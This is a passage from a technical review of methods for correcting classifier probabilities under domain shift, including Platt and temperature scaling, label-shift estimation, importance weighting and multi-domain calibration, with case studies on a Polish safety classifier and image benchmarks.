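*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared these methods on 21 kinds of classifier for tabular data, with no change of domain. Venn–Abers prediction lowered log loss by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Beta calibration helped most often, in 67% of cases, while Platt scaling helped in only half. Isotonic regression slightly raised the average log loss but lowered the Brier score by 3.7%, a pattern that a few extremely confident mistakes would cause.

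The methods seldom improved log loss for three of the strongest classifiers. Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that part of the harm may come from training on less data, because they took the calibration examples out of the training set. The average AUROC fell slightly after Platt scaling, which supports this explanation because Platt scaling with a positive slope cannot change AUROC. A team that labels new target data for an existing classifier does not lose training data in this way.

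### Retraining the head

Retraining the head can also change the ranking, because it uses the whole summary vector, while the other repairs use only the classifier's score. For example, if the target's annotators no longer count profanity that isn't aimed at anyone, retraining can reduce the weight the head gives to profanity.

A one-logit head on the smaller BERT model has 768 weights and a constant. With 769 labelled texts or fewer, some choice of weights will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Training would then enlarge the logits without limit. A penalty on the distance from the old weights prevents this and also keeps the head close to the original when there are few labels.

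A more flexible correction isn't always much better. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, a statistical test favoured refitting all the coefficients over recalibration, but the differences in discrimination and calibration were minor. Retraining makes most sense when AUROC has clearly fallen. Pall and Yadav's BERT classifier needed more than a new slope and intercept, since retraining it on 625 labelled Reddit comments raised its AUROC by almost 0.18.

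### How many labels?

Suppose we know the slope and need only the intercept. The second derivative of the total log loss with respect to the intercept is the sum of p(1 − p) over the labelled texts, which gives

standard error ≈ 1 / √(n × mean of p(1 − p)),

where p is the corrected probability. A text at 50% contributes 0.25 to the sum and a text at 99% only 0.01. In the running example the mean is 0.112, so 100 labels give a standard error of 1/√11.2, or about 0.3 logits.

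| Labelled texts | Standard error of the intercept | 95% range for a text whose corrected probability is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.60 | 24% to 76% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 36% to 64% |
| 400 | 0.15 | 43% to 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 45% to 55% |

The number of labels needed depends on the use. In this example, an intercept error of 0.3 lowers accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points, so 100 labels are plenty for moving the threshold. They are too few to tell whether 40% or 60% of the texts in a particular group are harmful.

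With 200 labels, fitting the slope as well raises the standard error of the intercept, which is the fitted value at z = 0, from 0.2 to about 0.6. The standard error of the fitted value at the boundary, z = 12, is still 0.2 because the labelled texts lie evenly on both sides of it. Fitting the slope adds uncertainty mainly at very high and very low scores.

All these figures assume that the texts are independent.

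### Which texts to label

A random sample of the target data is the simplest choice and the easiest to analyse. Choosing texts by their score also works, because the regression estimates the chance of harm at each score. Labelling only texts near the boundary can more than halve the number of labels needed to estimate the intercept, but it provides little information about the slope. Accuracy and ECE computed on a sample chosen by score must be weighted to represent the whole domain.

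Bias arises when something other than the score affects which texts get labels. Suppose the labelled texts come from user reports, and users report harmful texts five times as often as harmless ones with the same score. The odds of harm among the reported texts are then five times too high at every score, so the fitted intercept is too high by ln 5, or about 1.6. More reports would narrow the uncertainty around the estimate but leave this bias in place. Labels from moderators who see only flagged texts have a different problem. They can be used to correct scores above the flagging threshold, but any correction below it is extrapolation.

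**Rare positives.** If the probabilities are calibrated, the expected sum of p(1 − p) equals the expected sum of 1 − p over the positives alone. It can't exceed the number of positives, so the standard error of the intercept is at least about

1 / √(number of positives).

A standard error of 0.3 therefore requires at least 11 positives, no matter how many negatives there are. If 1% of the texts in the running example were harmful, reaching that standard error would require labelling about 1,300 randomly chosen texts, of which about 13 would be harmful. Labelling more of the highest-scoring texts finds positives faster, and the fit remains unbiased if the score alone determines which texts are labelled and the correction has the right form.

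If the labelled data contain no positives, the fitted intercept goes to minus infinity. Platt's original method prevents this by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With 100 harmless texts and no harmful ones, the fitted probabilities average about 1%.

A separate test set gives a fairer estimate of how much a correction helps, because the correction looks better on the labels used to fit it than it will on new ones. With k fitted parameters and n labels, the expected difference in log loss is about k/n. For a slope and intercept fitted on 100 labels, this is 0.02, which is small compared with the correction's 2.9 reduction in log loss in the running example. For isotonic regression or a new head, the difference can be larger than the improvement.

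When labels are scarce, cross-validation avoids setting aside a fixed part of them. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes Platt's version, which trains three classifiers, each on a different two-thirds of the data, fits a correction for each on the remaining third, and averages the three probabilities. With an already fine-tuned transformer, only the correction has to be fitted repeatedly, which takes seconds. All texts from the same author or conversation should go into the same part.

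### Eight labelled videos

Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, report a repair that seems to take very little effort. They studied video-language models, which answer questions about videos, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed to answer a question. They then applied a probe trained on one dataset to another, OVO-Bench, with 3,913 stretches of video from 42 videos.

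The probe's AUROC on OVO-Bench was 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on OVO-Bench itself. At its original threshold, the transferred probe called 99.3% of the stretches ready when only 13.1% were, so its accuracy was 13.8%. Fitting a new intercept on eight labelled videos raised accuracy to 86.5%. Labelling eight videos means labelling about 750 stretches on average, though stretches from the same video are far from independent.

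Ben-Ami and colleagues repeated the test in 12 settings. In seven of them, between 13% and 29% of the stretches were ready, and the old threshold was on average 23 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one. Recalibrating on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of that gap. In the other five settings, the classes were balanced and the gap was only 0.8 points. The same recalibration reduced accuracy there, presumably because using only eight videos added more noise than there was error to correct.

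The gain looks different beside a rule that always answers "not ready":

| Target data | Share ready | Old threshold | Intercept from eight videos | Best threshold | Always "not ready" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 13.1% | 13.8% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| Fine-grained Action | 27.3% | 57.6% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| NExT-GQA | 19.7% | 67.4% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 80.3% |
| ActivityNet | 18.5% | 47.2% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

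In all seven settings with few ready stretches, the best threshold beat the constant answer by at most 2.8 points. Such small gains are almost unavoidable when positives are rare and the AUROC is near 0.75. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold on OVO-Bench would gain only about a quarter of a point. With the labels, the probe no longer predicted "ready" nearly every time, but its yes-or-no predictions were still uninformative. Ben-Ami and colleagues accept this and use the probe to rank stretches of video instead.

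They also tried choosing the threshold by Youden's J, the share of positives caught minus the share of negatives wrongly flagged. On OVO-Bench, accuracy was then only 69.6%. But J weights both classes equally and is zero for a classifier that always gives the same answer, so it may be the better criterion where missing a ready moment is a serious error.

Ben-Ami and colleagues attribute the gain to the different share of ready stretches, but that difference can't fully explain the original failure. In the probe's training data, 68.8% of the stretches were ready, and label shift towards fewer ready ones would have lowered its average score. The average on OVO-Bench was 0.94, so something other than label shift must have raised the scores.

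### The Polish safety classifier

Górski and colleagues' Polish classifier, Baszta, shows what can go wrong when the target labels leave out an important kind of text. Baszta is a fine-tuned BERT-type encoder with a separate output for each of five categories. The target data are 520 harmful prompts from a benchmark called Gadzi Język. An early version, Baszta 0.2, gave these results:

| Category | Positives among 520 | AUROC | Mean probability for positives |
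|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 31 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Sexual content | 18 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Hate | 43 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Crime | 505 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Vulgar | 4 | 0.49 | 0.13 |

On source validation data, the mean probability for positives was 0.81 for self-harm and 0.78 for sexual content. Górski and colleagues conclude that the problem is calibration, not discrimination. This fits those two categories well but fits crime less well, since the ranking there was also weak. There were only four vulgar prompts, too few to judge that category.

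The fall in these averages also overstates the miscalibration, because even a calibrated classifier gives many positives low probabilities when positives are rare. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread and the same AUROC, calibrated probabilities would average about 0.45 for the self-harm prompts and 0.33 for the sexual ones. The actual averages of 0.27 and 0.21 are too low by a factor of about 1.6, rather than four. The crime probabilities are much further off, because 97% of the prompts are positive for crime.

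Górski and colleagues first fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on source validation data. The F1 score averaged over the five categories rose from 0.178 to 0.218 with Platt scaling and 0.216 with isotonic regression. Thresholds chosen using the benchmark's own labels gave 0.603. The corrections fitted on source data could not account for how far the scores would shift on the benchmark.

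For a later version, Baszta 1.0, they fitted a temperature and a threshold for each category on 172 of the target benchmark's prompts and tested on the other 348. Average F1 was 0.493 with a threshold of 0.5, 0.603 with the fitted thresholds, and 0.699 with both the fitted thresholds and temperatures. They conclude that temperature scaling transfers to the new domain but Platt scaling and isotonic regression do not.

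The experiments don't support that comparison. Platt scaling had source labels and Baszta 0.2, while temperature scaling had target labels and Baszta 1.0. There is also a mathematical objection. With temperature T and threshold t, the classifier flags a text when

σ(z/T) > t, which is the same as z > T ln(t / (1 − t)).

The right-hand side is a single number for each category, so a threshold on the original logits can produce the same decisions and the same F1. If the threshold search had been complete, adding a temperature could not have improved the best F1 on the 172 prompts.

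A coarse threshold search probably explains at least part of the difference. All the thresholds that Górski and colleagues report are multiples of 0.025, and the one for crime is 0.025 itself, with a temperature of 4.3. The temperature lowers the effective threshold for crime from a logit of −3.7 to −15.7, which is a probability of about one in seven million. It therefore let the search reach thresholds that its grid did not contain. Chance may also have contributed, since the 95% interval for the final F1 runs from 0.493 to 0.797, and the vulgar category, where much of the gain occurred, has only four positives in the benchmark.

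Every prompt in the benchmark is harmful in at least one category. Since 505 of the 520 prompts concern crime, flagging all of them as crime gives an F1 of 0.985 for that category, and the fitted threshold flagged nearly all of them. When Górski and colleagues tried the resulting settings on safe text, the classifier flagged every input. More labels from this benchmark would not have revealed the problem because it contains no safe text.

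Górski and colleagues then refitted the temperatures and thresholds on a balanced set with many safe texts, and the false-positive rate on safe text fell to 5.5%. But this set came from the source validation data, and average F1 on the benchmark was 0.496, almost the same as the 0.493 without correction. The refit made the classifier usable but removed its adaptation to the new domain. To keep the adaptation as well as the low false-positive rate, they would have needed safe prompts written in the same style as the harmful ones.

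Their calibration measures also suggest an offset. For Baszta 1.0 on all 520 prompts, the temperatures lowered the average Brier score from 0.075 to 0.068 but raised ECE from 0.092 to 0.107. If the only problem had been that the crime logits were too small, the right temperature would have been below 1. Dividing negative logits by 4.3 raises the probabilities, but never above 50%, and 97% of the prompts are positive. An intercept could have raised those probabilities above 50%.

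A fair test would fit temperature scaling and Platt scaling to the same version of Baszta on the same 172 prompts, then compare their log loss on the other 348. Platt scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so it can't do worse on the fitting data. On new prompts, its one extra parameter should raise log loss by only about 0.003 for a category with enough positives and negatives.

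## Correcting probabilities without target labels

Without target labels, a correction can use only the labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs. No such method works in every case. Suppose two companies moderate identical collections of texts, but half of the texts are harmful under one company's rules and only a fifth under the other's. A method that uses no labels from either company gives both the same probabilities. Calibrated probabilities average to the share of positives, so the average would have to be 50% for one company and 20% for the other. The best compromise is an average of 35%, which still leaves an ECE of at least 0.15 for both.

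Every method below therefore assumes something about how the target domain relates to the source. If the assumption is false, the correction can make the probabilities worse, and it may be impossible to tell from the unlabelled data.

### Estimating the new share of positives

Under label shift, the log-odds of every text change by the same amount, which depends only on the share of positives in each domain. The source share is known, so correcting the probabilities only requires estimating the target share, π.

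**Inverting the confusion matrix.** Label shift leaves the texts within each class unchanged, so the classifier catches the same share of harmful texts as before (the true-positive rate, TPR) and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones (the false-positive rate, FPR). Both rates come from labelled source data. The share of target texts that it flags is then

f = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π), which gives π = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

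In the running example, the classifier catches 84.1% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 15.9% of harmless ones. If it flags 19.3% of the target texts, then

π = (0.193 − 0.159) / (0.841 − 0.159) = 0.034 / 0.682 = 0.05.

Only 5% of the target texts are harmful, but the classifier flags almost four times as many. With more classes, the rates form a confusion matrix, whose entries give the probability of each predicted class for each true class. Multiplying the true class shares by this matrix gives the predicted shares, so multiplying the predicted shares by its inverse recovers the true ones. Lipton and colleagues popularised the method in 2018 as black-box shift estimation. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, points out that Forman had described it in 2008.

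The formula divides by TPR − FPR, which magnifies sampling error in f. With 1,000 target texts, the 95% range for π in this example is about 1.4% to 8.6%, which gives an offset between −4.3 and −2.4. With a weak classifier that caught 60% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 40% of harmless ones, an error of one percentage point in f would become an error of five points in π.

The greater danger is that the scores have moved for a reason other than a change in the share of harmful texts. Suppose half the target texts are harmful, as in the source data, but a change in writing style has raised every logit by 1. The classifier now flags 62% of the texts, and the formula gives π = 68%. The label-shift correction then adds 0.74 to logits that were already too high by 1, and accuracy falls from 81% to 76%. The same mistake would hurt a classifier like the Polish one, whose probabilities for truly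 harmful texts fell on new data. The formula would give a lower share of harmful texts, and the correction would reduce the probabilities further.

A large violation can be detected if it produces an impossible estimate. If the style change raised every logit by 4, the classifier would flag 92% of the texts and the estimated share would be 112%.

**Expectation-maximisation.** Saerens and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2002, which uses the probabilities themselves instead of the number of flagged texts:

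1. Start with π equal to the source share.
2. Correct every target text's logit for the current π by adding the label-shift offset, which is the log-odds of π minus the log-odds of the source share.
3. Set π to the average of the corrected probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until π stops changing.

In the running example, where 5% of texts are harmful, the estimated share of harmful texts starts at 50%, drops to 25%, 15% and 10% in the first three rounds, and eventually settles at 5%. The method returns both this share and the corrected probabilities.

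This works only if the original probabilities are calibrated on the source. Step 2 uses each text's odds to measure how much more likely the text would be if harmful than if harmless. Overconfident odds exaggerate that evidence, so the method gives too little weight to the new share. If the logits are 3s instead of s, the method settles at about 14%. With extremely large logits, every probability is close to 0 or 1, and the method returns the share of flagged texts, 19.3%.

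| Source logits | Share from matrix inversion | Share from expectation-maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| s | 5% | 5% |
| 3s | 5% | 14% |
| Extremely large | 5% | 19% |

Matrix inversion estimates the share correctly in all three rows because the scale of the logits doesn't affect which texts the classifier flags. But correcting the probabilities still requires removing the scale error, so temperature scaling on held-out source data should come first with either method.

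Moreo's experiments support recalibrating on source data before applying expectation-maximisation. They covered ten tabular datasets and four kinds of classifier. Each combination was tested on 100 samples of 250 items, with the share of positives chosen at random for each sample. Among 16 ways of correcting the probabilities, expectation-maximisation after recalibration on source data had the best average rank, 5.5. Expectation-maximisation alone averaged 5.7, and Platt scaling fitted on source data averaged 9.8. For neural networks, which tend to be overconfident, recalibrating first reduced the calibration error on seven of the ten datasets.

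Expectation-maximisation needs probabilities that are right for the old class shares, because it corrects for the new ones itself. Moreo also tried running it after a step that aims to calibrate the classifier on the target, and its average rank worsened to 7.8. In the worst case, a logistic regression on a dataset with 2% positives, the typical gap between stated and actual frequencies rose from about 10 percentage points to 49.

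Moreo's method, DMCal, avoids this requirement. It makes separate histograms of the source scores for positives and negatives, then finds the mixture of the two that best matches the histogram of target scores. The mixture gives the new share of positives and a corrected probability for each bin. Because DMCal uses source labels to relate scores to classes, it can correct a scale error and a change in class shares at the same time. Its average rank was 5.8.

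### Weighting the source examples

Under covariate shift, each text keeps its probability of being harmful, but the mix of texts changes. Importance weighting makes the labelled source examples resemble the target by giving each one the weight

w(x) = Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x),

which is how much more common such a text is in the target than in the source. One then fits a temperature, or a slope and intercept, by minimising the weighted log loss. The weights are justified because the average of any quantity over the source, multiplied by w, equals its average over the target:

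Σₓ Pₛ(x) w(x) L(x) = Σₓ Pₜ(x) L(x).

In the earlier example, 60% of the short source tweets with a score of 0.7 and 80% of the long ones were supportive, and half of the source tweets with this score were long. If 90% of the target tweets with this score are long, each long source tweet gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each short one 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted share of supportive tweets is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%, which is the correct probability for the target.

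For whole texts or images, nobody knows the densities Pₛ(x) and Pₜ(x). The usual solution is to train a second classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns an input a probability d of coming from the target, that input's weight is d/(1 − d). But this classifier must be well calibrated too. If its logits are three times too large, a correct weight of 5 becomes 5³, or 125.

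Importance weighting fails when the domains barely overlap. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 labelled source tweets are long, while 90% of the target tweets are. Each long tweet gets a weight of 90 and each short one a weight of about 0.1, so the ten long tweets carry 90% of the total weight. The effective sample size, a common measure of this problem, is the number of examples divided by the average squared weight, which here is about 12. If the source has no long tweets, weighting cannot make up for the missing data.

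Weighting can severely reduce the effective sample size even when the overlap looks reasonable. Suppose the two domains differ only in one normally distributed feature, whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations. The average squared weight is then e^(δ²). The table shows the effective sample size for 5,000 labelled source examples.

| Shift δ | AUROC for telling the domains apart | Effective sample size |
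|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 1,839 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 92 |
| 3 | 0.98 | under 1 |

Real domains often differ in topic, length and style at once, and a transformer can usually distinguish them easily. The weights are then least reliable, even though these are the cases that most need correction.

### Calibration, class frequencies and accuracy

Moreo shows that three problems on unlabelled data are equivalent: calibrating a classifier, estimating the share of positives, and predicting the classifier's accuracy. A perfect method for any one of them would solve the other two.

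The average of calibrated probabilities is the share of positives. In the other direction, a perfect estimator of the share could look at all the texts with the same score, and the share of positives among them would be the calibrated probability for that score. Accuracy follows from applying the calibrator separately to the flagged and the unflagged texts, because the average probability among the flagged texts is the share of correct flags. A perfect accuracy predictor also gives the share of positives:

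π = (accuracy on flagged texts) × f + (1 − accuracy on unflagged texts) × (1 − f).

In the label-shift example, 21.8% of the flagged texts and 1.0% of the unflagged texts are harmful, so π = 0.218 × 0.193 + 0.010 × 0.807 = 0.05.

Because the three problems are equivalent, the impossibility example rules out a perfect solution to any of them. The proofs also require the perfect method to work on any subset of the data, which real methods don't. For example, an estimator built for label shift assumes that the texts within each class look the same as in the source data, which is no longer true after selecting texts with scores between 0.6 and 0.8. This probably explains why, in the tabular experiments, Moreo's direct conversions of one kind of method into another did worse than methods designed for calibration under label shift.

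Moreo also tested covariate shift with text, using audience film reviews from IMDb, critics' film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and business reviews from Yelp. Moreo trained the classification heads of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on one source, then tested them on samples in which reviews from another source gradually replaced those from the first.

Neither of the two calibration methods designed for covariate shift had a better average rank than ordinary Platt scaling fitted on source reviews. Expectation-maximisation also did poorly, as expected when its assumption is wrong. Three converted methods did best, including a version of DoC (difference of confidences), which predicts accuracy from how far a classifier's average confidence has moved from its source value.

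Another of the three divides the target reviews into five bins by probability, averages the classifier's own probabilities in each bin, and smooths the result. This hardly changes the probabilities. For example, if the five averages are 0.02, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.98, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.89. The method's success suggests that leaving the classifier alone would have worked about as well as most of the corrections, but Moreo's baseline was Platt scaling, not the uncorrected classifier.

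Similar caution applies to the estimates of the share of positives. TransCal, a calibration method based on importance weighting, gave the best estimates on the reviews, which Moreo calls an astonishing result, but it may simply have pulled most probabilities towards 50%. All three review collections were balanced, so always guessing 50% would have been off by only about 2.5 percentage points on average, because of chance differences between samples. On the tabular data, where the true share varied from 0% to 100%, TransCal's average errors were between 15 and 24 points, not much better than the 25 points expected from always guessing 50%.

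Methods that estimated the share well under one kind of shift were often among the worst under the other. DoC was a partial exception and gave reasonable estimates under both. Moreo concludes that users need to be fairly sure which kind of shift they face.

### Learning from several source domains

Labelled data from several sources can show how the best temperature varies between domains. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, use this variation in three steps:

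1. Fit a separate temperature on labelled held-out data from each source domain.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts an example's temperature from the network's summary vector, using its domain's temperature as the target value.
3. For each new input, predict a temperature from its summary vector and divide its logits by that number.

The method assumes the unseen domain resembles one of the source domains or a mixture of them. If blurred photographs needed a temperature of 2 and clear ones needed 1, slightly blurred ones should need something in between. Yu and colleagues tested the method on three image collections. The table gives the average ECE on domains they had not used for calibration.

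| Network and images | Uncorrected | One temperature | Multi-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, corrupted photographs | 6.87% | 5.70% | 4.55% |
| ViT-Base (transformer), corrupted photographs | 4.09% | 4.01% | 3.86% |
| ResNet-50, microscope images of cells | 26.22% | 13.78% | 5.25% |
| ViT-Small (transformer), landmarks | 11.00% | 9.65% | 9.01% |

The gains were small for the transformers. Yu and colleagues' test on corrupted photographs also suited the method, because they calibrated on clean photographs and the weakest and strongest corruptions, then tested on the intermediate levels.

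**Consistency-guided temperature scaling.** Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*, look for a single temperature that suits unseen domains. They noticed that a network tends to be overconfident about images whose predictions change easily when the style or content changes. Inside a convolutional network, they treat the mean and spread of each feature map as an image's style and the normalised remainder as its content. They then give each source image the style of another image, or the content of another image from the same class, and choose T to minimise

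log loss + λ₁ × (change in prediction under new style) + λ₂ × (change in prediction under new content).

The method assumes that the unseen domain will vary in similar ways, and that steadier predictions there will be better calibrated. Raising the temperature T makes all predictions more alike, so the two extra terms generally favour a higher T. This improves calibration if the new domain makes the network more overconfident and worsens it otherwise.

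Choi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They used four image collections with four domains each, trained a ResNet-18 on three domains, and tested it on the fourth. The figures are ECE in percent.

| Unseen domain | Uncorrected | One source temperature | Multi-domain | Consistency-guided | Temperature from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, sketches | 14.62 | 14.21 | 15.18 | 2.38 | 4.07 |
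| PACS, photographs | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.49 | 8.59 | 1.15 |
| VLCS, Caltech photographs | 2.31 | 5.38 | 2.78 | 11.30 | 2.15 |
| PACS, average | 9.83 | 9.06 | 9.50 | 4.31 | 3.60 |
| Office-Home, average | 10.47 | 9.79 | 10.30 | 4.75 | 3.05 |
| Digits-DG, average | 12.55 | 11.08 | 10.85 | 6.53 | 4.74 |
| VLCS, average | 16.93 | 14.00 | 13.08 | 12.90 | 8.69 |

Consistency-guided scaling reduced the ECE in 13 of the 16 unseen domains. The other three were the only domains with an uncorrected ECE below 2.5%, and identifying them in advance would have required target labels. Multi-domain scaling did slightly worse than a single temperature on PACS and Office-Home, where it had only three source domains to learn from.

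Its division into style and content relies on the feature maps of convolutional networks, so that division would need a new definition for text transformers. Both methods only change temperatures, so neither can remove an offset.

### Eight image tasks and 420 models

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of these ideas in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They used eight tasks with natural changes in the data instead of artificial blur or noise. In two tasks, the new data were photographs of new subtypes of familiar objects and animals. In the others, they were images from wildlife cameras in new places, drawings and paintings in place of photographs, mammograms from other scanners, chest X-rays and retinal images from other hospitals, and tissue slides with different staining.

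For each task, Roschewitz and colleagues trained six kinds of network from scratch with five training losses, which makes 240 models. They trained another 180 starting from foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on broad collections of images. They then used ECE and the Brier score to compare ten ways of correcting the probabilities after training.

**Training losses.** Among uncorrected models trained from scratch, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE on new data in seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score in six. On the two tasks with new subtypes, its ECE was half that of ordinary cross-entropy. Neither technique was as consistent alone. But after a correction such as temperature scaling, no loss was consistently better than cross-entropy. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore see no need for a special loss if you plan to recalibrate.

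Adding irrelevant images to the source calibration set was the most effective change for single models. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, assigned each one equal probabilities for all classes, and added about one for every ten source images. They then fitted the temperature or another correction on the combined set. The same photographs helped with tasks as different as animal recognition and mammography.

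Ordinary temperature scaling with these extra images gave the most consistent results. It did at least as well as energy-based scaling, a newer method that sets a different temperature for each image and also uses unrelated images. With the extra images, the correction methods did not differ significantly. Density-aware calibration, which adjusts each temperature by how unusual an image is for the network, clearly helped on mammograms, had little effect on several other tasks, and sometimes made results worse.

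In the running example, adding unrelated data can improve calibration on the target but worsen it on the source. Suppose we fit the temperature of the calibrated classifier with logits s on the source texts plus one unrelated text for every ten of them. If the classifier gives the unrelated texts logits of 4 or −4, although it should give them a probability of 50%, the best temperature for the combined set rises from 1 to about 1.6. If the features are also weaker evidence in the target domain, as in the earlier example where the true log-odds were half the logit, ECE there falls from 0.10 to 0.03, but on the source it rises from 0 to 0.07. The unrelated texts contain no information about the target and only lower the classifier's confidence, so the method relies on the assumption that the classifier would otherwise be overconfident on the target.

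**Worse calibration on source data.** Roschewitz and colleagues found a trade-off on five of the eight tasks, where better calibration on new data often came with worse calibration on source data. Source calibration was sometimes substantially worse after adding unrelated images. This trade-off matters for a classifier that will handle both kinds of data.

**Foundation models.** Roschewitz and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated on new data than models trained from scratch, whichever correction was used. Adding unrelated images still helped, and temperature scaling with these images gave the best average of source and target calibration on six of the eight tasks. Larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated, and a transformer of the same size did better with pre-training than without, so size cannot explain the advantage.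 These results are compatible with the finding by Minderer and colleagues that more pre-training data had no consistent effect on calibration, because that study compared different amounts of pre-training, while Roschewitz and colleagues compared pre-training with none.

**Ensembles.** Roschewitz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of random groups of three models. These ensembles were better calibrated than single models on both source and new data, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall. Fitting a temperature for each model before averaging worked better on new data than fitting one temperature after averaging, although the second method worked better on source data for five tasks.

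A likely reason is that models disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. If three models give probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.30, the average is 0.73, so disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence. A temperature fitted after averaging on source data, where the models mostly agree, can partly undo this. Adding unrelated images to an ensemble's calibration set often made calibration worse on new data, perhaps because it made the ensemble underconfident. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member instead.

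All of these tests used images. Moreo's review experiments are similar tests on text, but they use far fewer models and no ensembles or unrelated calibration data. The results are also more informative about scale errors than about offsets, because most of the corrections leave every predicted class unchanged.
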